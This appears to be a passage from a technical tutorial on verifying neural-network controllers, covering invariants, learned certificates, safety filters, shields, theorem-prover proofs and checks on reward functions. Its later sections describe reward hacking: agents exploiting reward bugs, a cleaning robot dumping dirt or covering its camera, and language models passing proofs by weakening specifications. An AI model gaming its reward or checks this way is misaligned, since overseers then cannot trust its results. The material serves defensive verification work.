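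Much current research on networks in a control loop still verifies only a fixed number of time steps. *Closing the Loop* (2026), which presents a branch-and-bound method for such systems, includes the number of time steps, T, in its definition of the system. Other work avoids unrolling by checking the network separately from the proof about the whole system, as Daggitt and his co-authors did for their car. *Vancomycert* (2026), a case study of a drug-dosing controller, combines a checked property of the network with a separate invariant proof about how the drug moves through the body.

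### Where invariants come from

The limit of 9 for network C came from working out by hand where the level settles. In larger systems, finding the invariant is the hard part. Vediramana Krishnan, in a thesis on model checking, reduces proving safety to searching for the right inductive strengthening of the property. If the system is safe, the set of all reachable states is always a suitable invariant. But that set may be too complicated to compute or even to write down, and no algorithm finds a usable invariant in every case.

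The simplest way to find an invariant is to choose its form and search for the missing number. For network C, the form could be x ≤ c, with c between the highest starting level, 1, and the limit, 10. The engineer tries the midpoint. If the one-step query fails, a bounded check shows whether some run exceeds c. If one does, c is too low and the engineer has to raise it.

| Candidate | Highest next level | Outcome |
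|---|---|---|
| x ≤ 5.5 | 6.5 | Fails; a run passes 5.5 at step 5 |
| x ≤ 7.75 | 8.375 | Fails; a run passes 7.75 at step 7 |
| x ≤ 8.875 | 8.94 | Fails; a run passes 8.875 at step 11 |
| x ≤ 9.4375 | 9.22 | Holds |

If a candidate fails and the bounded check finds no run that exceeds it, c is probably too high. This is only a guess, because a longer run might exceed the candidate. A wrong guess wastes time but doesn't harm the proof, because the engineer only accepts a candidate that passes the one-step query.

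whiRL 2.0 includes a search of this kind, although its two examples concern one use of Aurora's network at a time. The first fixes excellent conditions and halves an interval of outputs until it has found, to a chosen precision, the largest cut in the sending rate that the network can make. The second looks for the range of sending ratios in which the network always lowers its rate. The searches take seconds.

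Amir and colleagues also trained several new copies of Aurora until they earned about the same reward as the original, and ran the second search on each. Some copies failed only when the highest recent sending ratio was at least twice the lowest, while others failed when the ratios passed a fixed value. The reward would not have revealed this difference, and a bound found for one copy may be wrong for another.

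Another approach uses counterexamples to induction to strengthen the candidate condition. If a good state leads to a bad one, the tool assumes that the good state is unreachable, excludes it from the candidate and checks again. Network C shows why the tool has to exclude more than the counterexamples. Levels above 9.636 lead to more than 10, so the new limit is 9.636. But levels above 9.570 lead to more than 9.636, and levels above 9.558 lead to more than 9.570. The limits approach 9.556 but never reach it. A tool that excludes everything above 9.5 completes the proof immediately. IC3, a widely used method for circuits, depends on generalising in this way. It describes the excluded state by a list of conditions and drops as many as it can while a one-step query still confirms the exclusion.

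An invariant set can be computed directly for some systems. *Computing the Maximal Controlled Invariant Set for Neural Network Control Systems* (Ye, Zhang and Xu, 2026) gives inner and outer approximations of the largest set of states from which some choice of actions keeps the system within its limits forever. The systems it covers combine a conventional model with a neural network that corrects the model's errors.

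### A network as the proof

A third approach is to train a function to serve as the invariant. A solver checks the trained function before anyone relies on it, so poor training can only waste time. *Neural Model Checking* (Giacobbe, Kroening and colleagues, 2024) applies this approach to liveness properties of digital circuits. The circuits are conventional hardware, and the neural network serves only as the certificate that proves the property.

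One of their examples is a buffer that fills up to seven packets, empties and fills again. The specification requires it to be full infinitely often and empty infinitely often. The method first translates the negation of the specification into a small automaton that runs alongside the circuit. A run violates the specification if it passes through marked states of the automaton infinitely often. In this example, that happens when the buffer, from some point on, is never full or never empty.

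Next, the tool simulates the circuit and the automaton from random states with random inputs and records pairs of consecutive states. It trains a network V to give each state a number, called a rank, that never rises from one state to the next and falls by at least ε on every step that leaves a marked state. For a step from s to s′, the training loss is

max(0, V(s′) − V(s) + ε·m(s))

where m(s) is 1 if s is marked and 0 otherwise. The loss must reach exactly zero, because a positive value means that some recorded step already breaks the rule. For the buffer, the trained ranks work as a countdown. While the automaton is waiting for a buffer that is never full again, the rank starts at 14 just after the buffer was full and drops by one per step, reaching 1 when it is full again.

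Finally, the tool rounds the weights so that the network uses only integer arithmetic, and uses an SMT solver to search for any single step that breaks the rule. If the solver finds one, the step is added to the training data and training resumes. If it finds none, this proves the property for runs of any length. The circuit has finitely many states, so the rank has a lowest value and cannot fall infinitely often. No run can therefore pass through marked states infinitely often, which a violation would require.

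The test set contained 194 tasks based on ten textbook designs, with five hours allowed for each. The method solved 180. The best commercial tool solved 156, and of two academic model checkers, nuXmv solved 117 and ABC solved 57. On one design, a display controller, training got stuck before the loss reached zero, and the method solved none of the ten tasks. Only four tasks needed retraining after a counterexample. Training usually took minutes, and on 97% of the tasks the solver's check took longer than the training.

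### One function for rank and invariant

The 2024 method requires the rank to fall even in states that no run can reach. K-induction had the same difficulty with network C. If the unreachable states contain a loop through a marked state, no rank can fall all the way around it, so no certificate exists even if the circuit is correct.

Giacobbe, Kroening and colleagues, in *Let a Neural Network Be Your Invariant*, removed this obstacle in 2025 by adding a threshold κ. States with V(s) ≤ κ belong to the invariant, and the method ignores all others. A valid certificate has to meet two conditions:

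V(s) ≤ κ for every initial state s

if V(s) ≤ κ and T(s, s′), then V(s′) ≤ V(s) − m(s)

The second condition makes the rank fall by at least 1 after a marked state and keeps it from rising after any other state. A rank that starts at or below κ therefore stays there, which keeps each run inside the invariant, so one function supplies both the invariant and the rank.

Safety properties fit the same scheme. Once a run violates one, the automaton stays in a marked state forever. No rank can fall forever, so a valid V must give all such states a value above κ, which proves them unreachable.

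The 2025 tool also trains differently, starting with no data and a linear function. A mixed-integer solver searches for integer weights that satisfy both conditions on all the steps collected so far. A second solver searches the whole system for a step that violates either condition, and the tool adds any such step to the data. If no weights fit, the tool enlarges the network by one unit and tries again, up to five times. Linear functions alone solved 48% of the tasks, and networks raised the share to 87%.

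The new test set had 634 tasks, and the table compares the results with those of nuXmv, ABC and rIC3, three leading model checkers.

| Property | Tasks | Neural certificate | nuXmv | ABC | rIC3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 206 | 190 | 206 | 206 | 196 |
| Liveness | 219 | 192 | 180 | 78 | 110 |
| Both together | 209 | 172 | 154 | 96 | 129 |

Training brought no advantage for pure safety, where the certificate is just an invariant. Two conventional tools solved every safety task, while the learned certificates missed 16, all from one design. Training helped when a proof also needed a rank. Giacobbe and colleagues warn that the designs are textbook-sized and may not represent other work. The method also excludes systems with procedure calls or dynamic data structures.

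### Certificates for learned controllers

When the system contains a network, the solver has to reason about both the controller and the certificate networks. Training the two together can make this easier. Mandal and colleagues did so for their spacecraft, with a certificate V that must satisfy four conditions. V is at most β in every initial state, and at least α in every unsafe state, where α > β. Outside the docking area, wherever V is at most β, each step lowers it by at least ε. Finally, V never falls below γ. A run that starts with V at or below β can then never reach an unsafe state, and it has to enter the docking area after at most about (β − γ)/ε steps, because V would otherwise fall below γ.

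Marabou checked these conditions piece by piece over the state space. The team added each counterexample to the training data with extra weight, and alternated training and checking until no counterexamples remained. This guaranteed both the speed limit and docking, whereas k-induction had established only part of one guarantee. They describe it as their most complete result.

Dividing the state space into pieces becomes impractical with hundreds of state variables, whereas a spacecraft moving in a plane has only four. Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour (2026) avoid this problem for monotone systems in *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity*. A system is monotone if raising any part of the state, or any input, never lowers any part of the next state. For example, adding cars to one road never reduces the number of cars elsewhere a moment later. The unsafe set must also be closed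 upwards, meaning that any state above an unsafe state is also unsafe.

The tank with network C meets both requirements. A higher current level never leads to a lower next level, and every level above 10 is unsafe. Checking the single level x = 9 is therefore enough to prove x ≤ 9 invariant, because every lower level leads to a next level that is no higher. Alavi and colleagues use the same idea in many dimensions. They train a monotone certificate and check it only at the boundaries of finitely many cells, by querying a simulator. Their certificates may also be K-inductive, meaning that K consecutive values below a threshold guarantee that the next value is also below it. They report certifying a network of oscillators with 13,659 state variables and a traffic network with 1,000.

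The method assumes that the system is monotone, and a learned controller can easily make it non-monotone. For example, if a tank controller released more than one extra unit of water for each unit rise in the level, a higher level would lead to a lower one on the next step, and a check at x = 9 would not establish anything about the levels below. Alavi and colleagues point out that any system can be embedded in a larger monotone one, but an engineer who applies their method directly must first show that the system with its controller is monotone.

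## Proving a safety layer with a theorem prover

K-induction and certificate search require a solver to reason about the network and its surroundings together. A theorem prover lets the engineer separate the two. In the proof for the car in a crosswind, a verifier established a property of the network, and the prover used it as a lemma in the proof about the whole system.

This division makes sense because a verifier cannot prove properties by induction over time, and a prover can check a network only slowly. In *CheckINN*, Desmartin, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2022) proved properties of aircraft collision avoidance networks inside the prover Imandra, but report that it did not match the performance of dedicated verifiers. According to *Vehicle* (Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues, 2025), the largest network verified entirely inside an interactive prover had a few hundred units, whereas dedicated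 verifiers have handled up to millions.

### An unbounded proof for the tank

Suppose that retraining has produced a new controller for the invented tank, network B:

N(x) = 0.5·max(0, x − 7)

The level after the next step is x + 1 − N(x), which is at most 10 exactly when N(x) ≥ x − 9. The engineer therefore asks the verifier to establish this lemma:

N(x) ≥ x − 9 for all x in [0, 10]

The verifier searches for a level x between 0 and 10 with N(x) < x − 9 and returns UNSAT. This is easy to confirm by hand. Up to level 7, the outflow is 0 and x − 9 is negative. Above 7, the outflow is 0.5·(x − 7), which is at least x − 9 for every level up to 11.

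The prover then uses induction. The level starts at 1 or below. If the level x is between 0 and 10 at some step, the lemma applies, and the next level is at most x + 1 − (x − 9) = 10.

This argument has a gap that is easy to miss on paper. The lemma covers only levels from 0 to 10, so the induction also has to show that the level never falls below 0. A prover will not accept the proof without this step, which needs a second lemma, N(x) ≤ x + 1 on the same range. Network B satisfies it, because it releases nothing up to level 7 and at most 1.5 units after that. The complete theorem reads:

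for every function f, if x − 9 ≤ f(x) ≤ x + 1 for all x in [0, 10], then every run of the tank with f as its controller stays between 0 and 10

The theorem doesn't contain network B's values of 0.5 and 7, so after retraining the engineer only has to repeat the two queries. For network A, the verifier would return a level such as 9.8, the same weakness that the one-step query exposed. Network C is safe but also fails, because it breaks the inequality at levels above 9.5, which it never reaches. To prove C safe, the engineer would need a version of the theorem for levels up to 9, the invariant found earlier.

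Network B satisfies x − 8.5 ≤ N(x) ≤ x on the whole range, so the engineer can weaken the assumptions about the tank. With these limits, the same induction works for any inflow between 0 and 1.5 units, even one that changes from step to step.

### What a safety layer must satisfy

The two inequalities in the theorem are a control envelope. At level x, any outflow between x − 9 and x + 1 is safe, so at level 10 the controller may release anything from 1 to 11 units. Instead of proving that a network stays inside the envelope, the engineer can put a filter between the network and the valve:

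```c
double filter(double x, double u) {
  if (!(u >= x - 9 && u <= x + 1)) u = 1;
  return u;
}
```

The filter lets a proposed outflow u through if the envelope contains it. Otherwise it releases 1 unit, which matches the inflow and holds the level steady.

The filter's code must release only admissible actions, whatever the network proposes. A network's arithmetic can end in NaN ("not a number"), the result of 0/0, and in C an ordering comparison with NaN is always false. A filter that tested `u < x - 9 || u > x + 1` would therefore pass NaN on to the valve, whereas the version above replaces it. A bounded model checker finds this bug in a single call with a symbolic u. Since the filter contains no loop, a clean result for the version above covers all its executions.

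Every state the system can reach must also have an admissible action, and the fallback must be admissible there. For the tank, the fallback action 1 lies between x − 9 and x + 1 at every level x from 0 to 10, so both requirements hold.

The fallback is harder to design when the equipment is slower. Suppose the valve can change its outflow by at most 0.5 units per step. The tank is at 8.9 with the valve shut, and the controller proposes to keep it shut. A filter that checked only the next level would allow this, because 9.9 is below the limit. But on the following step the valve can release at most 0.5 units, so the level rises to at least 10.4, which is over the limit. A correct envelope has to leave room for the level to rise while the valve opens. Opening it from shut to 1 unit takes two steps and adds another 0.5 to the level, so the controller may keep the valve shut only if the next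 level is at most 9.5.

### Offline proof and run-time filter

With a filter, the safety proof covers the filter, the fallback and the model of the environment, but not the network. It therefore holds for a network of any size, including those far too large for a verifier to analyze.

The tank's filter can keep the system safe but stop the network from controlling it. Suppose network A runs behind the filter, starting from level 1. After ten steps the level is 9.73, and the network proposes to release 0.68 units when the envelope requires at least 0.73. The filter releases 1 unit instead, which leaves the level at 9.73, so the network makes the same proposal on the next step and the filter rejects it again. From then on the fallback controls the tank, and the system no longer serves any other goals the network may have had, such as saving energy. Network B's two lemmas prove that it never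 triggers the filter.

An offline proof exposes such conflicts before deployment and adds no component that could fail in operation. It is the better choice when the verifier can handle the network, although the engineer has to run the verifier again after each retraining. The engineer can add a filter for the states in which the proof fails.

### An envelope for cruise control

The tank changes only in discrete steps, but a car keeps moving between its controller's decisions. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) extends the offline proof to such systems with a method called VerSAILLE. Its main example is a car following another that drives at constant speed. The state is the gap p and the speed v at which the gap is closing. At least every T seconds, a network chooses how hard to brake, from −A (full acceleration) to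 B (full braking). The gap must stay above zero.

The work begins with an envelope, written in differential dynamic logic (dL), a logic for programs that combine computation with differential equations. The envelope always allows full braking. It allows the car to keep its speed for the next T seconds if

2B·(p − T·v) > v²

It allows any other braking strength b under a similar condition on the gap and speed after T seconds, with an extra clause for when the gap is smallest partway through the interval.

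A person then proves in KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for dL, that a car that follows the envelope never hits the one in front. The proof uses the invariant 2Bp > v², which means the gap exceeds the braking distance, v²/(2B). (The paper prints ≥, but with exact equality, full braking would stop the car only at the moment of contact.) Under full braking, 2Bp and v² both decrease at the rate 2Bv, so their difference stays constant and the invariant continues to hold.

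The evaluation uses B = 100 and T = 0.1. A car 50 units behind and closing at 95 units per second satisfies the invariant, because v² is 9,025 and 2Bp is 10,000. If it kept that speed for 0.1 seconds, the gap would shrink to 40.5 units and 2Bp would fall to 8,100, which is less than v², so the envelope requires the car to brake. At a closing speed of 80, the car could keep its speed, because 2Bp would still be 8,400 after 0.1 seconds and v² is only 6,400.

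### From the envelope to the network

The envelope is a program with choices, but a verifier needs a formula. ModelPlex, an existing tool, derives one automatically. It produces a monitor M(p, v, b), a formula that holds only if the envelope could have chosen braking strength b at gap p and closing speed v. Engineers can also evaluate this formula while the car drives, as the test in a filter. VerSAILLE uses it offline, in a query about the network N:

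2Bp > v² ∧ ¬M(p, v, N(p, v))

A solution would be a state inside the invariant where the network outputs an action the envelope does not allow. States outside the invariant don't matter, because a car that follows the envelope never enters them.

If the verifier finds no solution, a transfer theorem extends the safety result from the envelope to the network. Teuber and colleagues prove the theorem by induction over the rounds of decision and motion. The car starts inside the invariant, where every action of the network satisfies the monitor. The envelope therefore allows that action, and every action it allows keeps the car inside the invariant until the next decision. The tank's proof has the same structure, with the two inequalities as the monitor.

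The theorem holds for trips of any length, provided the gap never exceeds 100 and the relative speed never exceeds 200 in either direction. The query covers only this range because a network can behave arbitrarily on inputs outside the range it was trained on.

### Queries with curved boundaries

Most neural-network verifiers can't handle the term v² because they accept only linear conditions in a fixed format. The formulas from ModelPlex contain products like this one, as well as nested combinations of "and" and "or". Teuber and colleagues therefore developed a second method, Mosaic, which breaks such a query into pieces that an ordinary verifier can process.

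Mosaic encloses each curved boundary between straight segments, then cuts the input space into regions so that the verifier examines each region only once. This avoids the enormous number of cases that a straightforward rewriting can produce. For one of the collision avoidance networks, up to 39 trillion combinations of conditions were logically possible, and Mosaic reduced them to about 19,000 queries.

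The straight segments can cause false alarms, because a point may violate the linear version of the condition but not the original. Mosaic uses an SMT solver to check each alarm exactly against the original curved condition. Around any counterexample, a ReLU network is a single linear function, so the solver doesn't have to handle the whole network. The number of variables in each check depends on the number of inputs (two for the cruise controller), not the number of units. These exact checks make the method complete for ReLU networks, so it eventually either proves the property or finds a real counterexample.

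### Results for cars, aircraft and an airship

Teuber and colleagues trained two cruise controllers, with 128 and 256 ReLU units, and analysed them with their tool N3V, which implements Mosaic. Each analysis took between 47 and 300 seconds. The larger network chose a forbidden action for about 3% of its inputs, and some of these led to a crash. The team trained it further, starting about 13% of the runs inside the counterexample regions N3V had listed. After two rounds, the network was safe except at gaps below 0.08, where an emergency brake could take over.

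The next test concerned networks that advise pilots how to avoid a collision, for example by climbing at 1,500 feet per minute or more. There is one network for each previous advisory, and each has 270 units, the largest size that the team verified. The team used an envelope that Jeannin and colleagues had already proved safe in dL, and assumed that the other aircraft flies level. The team proved the networks for "do not climb" and "do not descend" safe in about 20 minutes each, but the other six were unsafe. In one case, the network advised a climb and then reversed it to a descent, which caused a near collision six seconds later. The tool found the first counterexample within 2 to 83 minutes and took four to five hours to list all the counterexample regions, between about 5,000 and 49,000 per network. When the team let the other aircraft climb or descend, a less thorough search also found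 counterexamples for the two networks that had been safe.

The third system was an airship that steers around obstacles in gusty wind. Its controller had completed a 30,000-step evaluation without a crash, yet N3V found potentially unsafe actions in large parts of the input space. The evaluation drew gusts at random, and the dangerous sequences were so rare that none occurred.

Teuber and colleagues also compared N3V with four tools that compute a controlled system's motion for a limited time. On 0.009% of the cruise controller's state space, NNV took 711 seconds to prove safety for a tenth of a second, and the other three tools returned no definite answer. N3V took 124 seconds to prove the retrained network safe for trips of any length. The team tried up to 12 settings per tool, though the tools' own developers might have found better ones. The tasks also differ, because the time-bounded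 tools work out how the car moves, whereas N3V relies on an earlier proof about the motion.

The team then tried to get an unbounded guarantee from NNV by checking whether the car could leave the invariant. NNV cannot represent the curved boundary, so they had to approximate it and leave out a strip of states along the edge. With one choice of settings, even the original network passed the check, although they had concrete counterexamples for it. Most of the dangerous states lay in the omitted strip.

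These results strongly support the method when someone already has an envelope. Otherwise, a person has to find and prove one, although a tool called CESAR can synthesise some automatically. The networks are also small. Teuber and colleagues describe 270 units as the current frontier for properties that cover a network's whole input space.

### Shields from finite models

If a system has finitely many states, an algorithm can compute the envelope, so nobody has to write a proof for each system. The result is called a shield. *Formal Methods for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Goodall, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) describes the procedure. The algorithm first deletes all bad states. It then deletes every state in which every available action might lead to a deleted state, and repeats this step until there are no more states to delete. In each remaining state, the shield permits only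 the actions that cannot lead to a deleted state.

In the example of the tank with the slow valve, if levels and outflows come only in multiples of 0.5, the algorithm first deletes all states with levels above 10. It then deletes the state with level 10 and the valve shut, because opening the valve by 0.5 still leads to 10.5. Another pass deletes nothing more. The state with level 9.5 and the valve shut remains because the valve can open in time, so the algorithm gives the same limit as the earlier calculation.

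Some rules depend on the past, such as a rule that the valve must open on the step after an alarm. The algorithm handles these rules by adding the state of a small automaton to the system's state, so that each combined state records whether an alarm has just sounded.

When the network outputs a forbidden action, the shield replaces it with a permitted one. The network can also train with the shield in place. This reduces the kind of conflict that network A had with its filter, because the network learns the best behaviour among the safe options before deployment.

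If the initial state remains after the deletions, no controller behind the shield can ever reach a bad state, provided the model includes every transition that can really occur. The algorithm doesn't need the probabilities of these transitions. But the guarantee applies to the finite model, and water levels are real numbers, so the engineer still has to show that the rounded levels account for everything the real tank can do. A proof in dL covers continuous states and motion directly.

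In many systems, every action carries some risk, so no state counts as safe. For these systems, Goodall and colleagues ask only that the probability of ever reaching a bad state stay below some ε. Computing this shield requires the transition probabilities, or at least reliable ranges for them, so an error in these numbers can invalidate the result.

A fixed limit per step is not enough to keep the total risk below ε. If each step carried an independent risk of 0.1%, the probability of a failure within 1,000 steps would be about 63%. The shield therefore has to manage a risk budget for the entire run. In one of the tutorial's examples, the budget is 0.5, and an action leads to two possible states with probabilities 0.1 and 0.9. If the controller takes no risk in the less likely state, it can accept a risk of up to 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, in the other.

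### One specification for three tools

When a proof depends on several tools, the engineer has to state the network's property separately for each one, as a loss function for training, a query for the verifier, and a logical formula for the prover. These versions may not agree. The Vehicle language generates all three from a single specification.

The car in the crosswind shows how the versions can drift apart. Its condition on the network applies when both position readings lie between −3.25 and 3.25 metres, but the network does not receive metres. Before each use, the program converts positions from the range −4 to 4 into numbers between 0 and 1, so 3.25 becomes 0.90625. One of the two queries that Vehicle generates for the verifier Marabou looks for inputs x₀ and x₁ between 0.09375 and 0.90625, with network output y₀, for which

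16x₀ − 8x₁ + y₀ ≤ 2.75

This is half of the original condition in the network's units, but an expert on cars would hardly recognise it. An engineer converting the condition by hand could easily get a constant wrong, and the verifier would then prove a property of the network that the system's proof cannot use. With Vehicle, the engineer writes the condition in metres and the compiler converts it. If Marabou finds a counterexample, Vehicle converts it back into metres.

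For training, Vehicle turns the specification into a number that measures how badly the network violates it. For the tank's lemma, this number could be max(0, x − 9 − N(x)), which is zero wherever the lemma holds. Training reduces the violation but may not eliminate it, so the verifier still has to check the trained network.

For the prover, Vehicle generates Agda code that refers to the network only by name and states that it has the property. Agda queries Vehicle to check whether Marabou has verified this statement, rather than proving it itself. Repeating the verification each time would take too long, because people often run Agda's checker several times a minute. Vehicle therefore stores the result with a hash, a short fingerprint of the network file. If someone retrains the network, the hash no longer matches and the Agda proof fails until Marabou has checked the new version.

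Agda thus relies on Vehicle and Marabou for the lemma about the network. Daggitt and colleagues have proved in Agda that Vehicle translates specifications correctly for training and for the verifier, but they have not proved this for the prover. Vehicle also accepts only properties that Marabou can handle, so it would reject the cruise-control query because of the term v². They describe their car as a toy example and consider real vehicles much harder, since the controller must also reach destinations and avoid obstacles.

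### Proofs written by language models

Proving properties of the system around the network takes skill, but language models can now do part of the work. *Curriculum Proof Repair with Learned Counterexamples* (Sun, Yang and Pei, 2026) measures how often models can repair failed proofs in Verus, a verifier for Rust programs. A Verus proof consists of annotations in the program, such as loop invariants, and an SMT solver checks that they establish the specification. The programs are conventional software, but finding an invariant for a loop is much like finding one for a controller.

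Their own model, TopoVerus, has 32 billion parameters. Given a failed proof and the error message, it describes a program state in which the proof fails, explains the fault and writes a new proof. It can repeat this up to ten times. In one example, a program scans a list of prices for the best profit so far, and the faulty invariant compared this profit with those possible across the entire list. The model gave the prices 5, 3 and 7 as a counterexample. Before the scan starts, the best profit so far is 0, but buying at 5 and selling at 7 would earn 2. The invariant should have covered only the prices already scanned.

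The table gives the share of problems solved in one attempt. The largest of the seven benchmarks contains programs with disguised variable names. Another consists of tasks from systems software, including a memory allocator. The overall figure for AutoVerus, an earlier repair system, is an average calculated from its results on the seven benchmarks.

| System | All 471 problems | Disguised names (266) | Systems software (53) |
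|---|---|---|---|
| TopoVerus | 61.6% | 69.9% | 30.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 55.9% | 62.0% | 75.5% |
| AutoVerus | about 17% | 13.2% | 7.5% |

With three attempts, TopoVerus solved 72.2% of all problems. Its single-attempt lead over Claude Sonnet 4.5 comes mainly from the benchmark with disguised names and a set of 89 algorithmic problems. TopoVerus solved 49.4% of the algorithmic problems and Claude solved 26.7%. On systems software, which is the closest to what engineers would want to verify, Claude did far better. Claude Sonnet 4.5 is a general model from 2025, so newer ones may well exceed these figures.

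The experiment also supports searching for a counterexample before attempting a proof. Sun and colleagues compared two versions of their model before any reinforcement learning. The version that first wrote out a counterexample solved 50.5% of the problems in one attempt, compared with 39.3% for the version that explained each error in ordinary prose. These counterexamples may be wrong, but a wrong one can only waste an attempt, because Verus checks the final proof.

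Verus cannot check whether the model has proved the right theorem. The easiest way to repair a failed proof is often to weaken the specification or change the program. Sun and colleagues therefore run a separate tool that compares the files before and after a repair and rejects the repair if anything except the proof has changed. The success rates above count only repairs that pass this test.

### Reviewing the theorem

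Suppose an engineer asks a language model to prove the false claim that network A never lets the tank exceed 10. The model could add the assumption that at most 0.7 units flow in per step. The level would then never exceed 9.8, so the theorem would be true and a prover would accept the proof. But the proof would not apply to a tank with an inflow of one unit per step.

A program that compares files would catch this change. But if the engineer had mistakenly written 0.7 in the original statement, it would preserve the error. The risk of a wrong statement grows when a model writes both the statement and the proof. In Wang, Chen and colleagues' study of contest programs, only about a quarter received a faithful specification.

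An engineer doesn't need to read a machine-written proof if a small kernel has checked it, but still needs to read the theorem. For the tank, the theorem includes the equation for the next level, the range of starting levels, the conditions on the controller and the limit of 10. The engineer also needs to read everything the prover accepted without proof, which with Vehicle includes the statement about the network.

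The tests for a harness also work for a theorem. The engineer can check that network B meets the theorem's conditions, since a theorem that applies to no controller is vacuous. The engineer can also check network A against them. If A meets the conditions and the theorem still guarantees a limit of 10 with an inflow of one unit, then the theorem's equation for the tank must be wrong.

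## Checking reward functions and reward models

A filter limits the actions a network can take, but the reward shapes which ones it learns to attempt. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each one and adjusts its behaviour to increase the total. A reward function computes the reward by a written rule, whereas a reward model is a network trained to compute it.

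Agents often learn to exploit loopholes in their reward, which researchers call reward hacking. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) describes a hypothetical agent that discovers a buffer overflow in its reward function and uses it to get an extremely high reward. Bounded model checkers can find such memory errors without a custom specification. In most loopholes, however, the code correctly implements a rule that is itself wrong. To find these, the engineer has to state what the reward is for.

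### Properties a solver can check

Some useful properties concern a single step. The engineer can check that the reward always stays between two limits and is never NaN. Monotonicity compares two calls to the reward function. If two situations are identical except that one is better in some respect, the better one must not receive a lower reward.

Other properties concern whole runs. One is that a run that breaks a safety rule never earns a higher total reward than a run that follows it. A harness can check this by unrolling two runs from the same start and comparing their totals. This property is very strict, because a robot that stands still also follows the rule, so the engineer may prefer to compare violating runs with a reference run that completes the task. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) recommends a similar comparison of trajectories as a sanity check. It also describes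 a common loophole in which an agent moves in circles, collecting a reward for progress on every lap without ever reaching its goal. The engineer can rule this out by checking that no cycle of states earns a positive total.

As with any other harness, the statement of intent behind these properties must not come from the code under test.

### A cleaning robot that dumps its dirt

As an invented example, a cleaning robot works in a room with d items of dirt. On each step it can collect an item, dump one from its bin or do nothing. It receives a reward of 1 for each item collected and no penalty for dumping. The engineer wants to reward only the removal of the original dirt, so the specification is that the total reward never exceeds d. The total is undiscounted, so late rewards count as much as early ones.

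To break this limit, the robot has to collect d + 1 times. The room holds only d items, so the robot must also dump at least once, and the shortest violation takes d + 2 steps. With d = 10, a violation takes at least twelve steps, so a ten-step check finds nothing. With d = 1, the same check finds a violation in three steps (collect, dump, collect), which earns 2. The small-scope hypothesis holds here, so the engineer can let the solver choose d.

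The robot can alternate between collecting and dumping items forever, so its total reward has no upper limit. Discounting makes the total finite but doesn't remove the incentive to do this. If each reward counts 1% less for every step of delay, alternating forever yields a total of about 50, whereas collecting ten items and stopping yields about 9.6.

Charging 1 per item dumped repairs the reward. Let x be the dirt on the floor and r the total reward so far. Collecting lowers x by one and raises r by one, and dumping does the opposite, so

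x + r = d

holds after every step. Since x is never negative, r never exceeds d in a run of any length. The total equals the initial dirt minus the final dirt. The engineer needs the full equation as the inductive invariant, because r ≤ d alone fails the one-step query. The solver can start from an unreachable state with r = d and an item still on the floor, and let the robot collect it.

The same idea works for other rewards. Suppose the engineer finds a function h of the state such that every step satisfies

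R(s, a, s′) ≤ h(s) − h(s′)

where R is the reward for action a. Adding this up along a run shows that the total is at most h at the start minus h at the end, so no cycle can earn a positive total. For the repaired robot, h is the dirt on the floor. For the original robot no h works, because collecting would have to lower h by at least 1, and dumping, which restores the earlier state of the room, could not raise it. A solver can check a proposed h one step at a time, as it checks a rank.

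### Covering the sensor

The proof assumes that the reward code has access to the true amount of dirt on the floor. Suppose the code instead uses a camera's count of the dirt, adding 1 to the reward whenever the count falls by one and subtracting 1 whenever it rises by one. If the robot covers the camera, the count drops to zero and the robot receives a reward of d without cleaning anything. The total reward still equals the initial count minus the final count and still doesn't exceed d, so the proof remains valid for the count.

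To expose this fault, the engineer must give the model separate variables for the dirt and the count, and add an action that covers the camera. The engineer must also tighten the property to require that the total never exceed the dirt actually removed. The solver then finds a violation in one step. Without the camera-covering action, the count always equals the dirt, and even the stricter property can be proved.

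*AI Finds A Way* (2026) distinguishes flawed reward signals from environments with too few constraints, though it notes that the boundary is fuzzy. Dumping exploits the reward rule, so the engineer changes the rule, whereas covering the camera exploits the environment and is better fixed by mounting the camera out of reach. *Train What You Deploy* (2026) describes a similar precaution in training coding agents. The system copies the test program into the agent's workspace only after the agent has finished, then runs and deletes it, so the agent can't see its grader. The team also ran all 14,601 training environments beforehand and marked 6.9% as invalid, mostly for failing a test of their own starting state.

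### Potential-based shaping

Agents learn slowly if the only reward comes at the end of a long task, so engineers often add smaller rewards for progress. This practice, called shaping, can create new loopholes. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) recounts an experiment in which an agent learning to ride a bicycle was rewarded for riding towards a goal but not penalised for riding away. It rode in circles around its starting point.

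A remedy comes from Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. The engineer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds the following reward to a step from s to s′:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the discount factor, the amount by which each step of delay multiplies a reward. Over a run of T steps, the intermediate potentials cancel and the discounted sum of these additions is

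γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

If γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded, the left-hand term vanishes as the run gets longer. The remaining term depends only on the starting state, so every policy (a rule for choosing actions) gains or loses the same amount, and the best policy doesn't change. Without discounting, the result also holds if every run ends in the same final state.

In Klassen's example, every step before the goal has a reward of −1. If a step to the right also gets a bonus of 3, a step right and a step left together give a reward of 1, so the bicycle can keep gaining reward by going back and forth forever. If the bonus is instead the change in a potential that rises by 3 with each position to the right, a step left subtracts 3, and the two steps together give −2, as they did without shaping.

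Ng and his co-authors also proved a converse, that any other kind of added reward can change the best policy, and an engineer needs to know more about the environment to rule this out. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extends their result to the full set of reward transformations that preserve optimal policies.

A solver can check a shaping term in one query, without a model of the environment, by searching for a pair of states where the code's output differs from γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). But if the best policy under the original reward is dangerous, it remains the best policy after potential-based shaping, so safety requirements belong in the original reward.

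### Reward machines and temporal logic

Some rewards depend on what happened earlier. For example, a cleaning robot might earn a reward for emptying its bin at a station, but only if it has collected something since it last emptied the bin. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte and Klassen, 2020) proposes writing such rewards as finite state machines. *Specification-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Jothimurugan, 2023) defines a reward machine by a finite set of states, an initial state, a rule for moving between states and a separate reward function for each state. The bin example needs only two states, "empty" and "carrying", and the robot gets the reward only if it visits the station in the "carrying" state.

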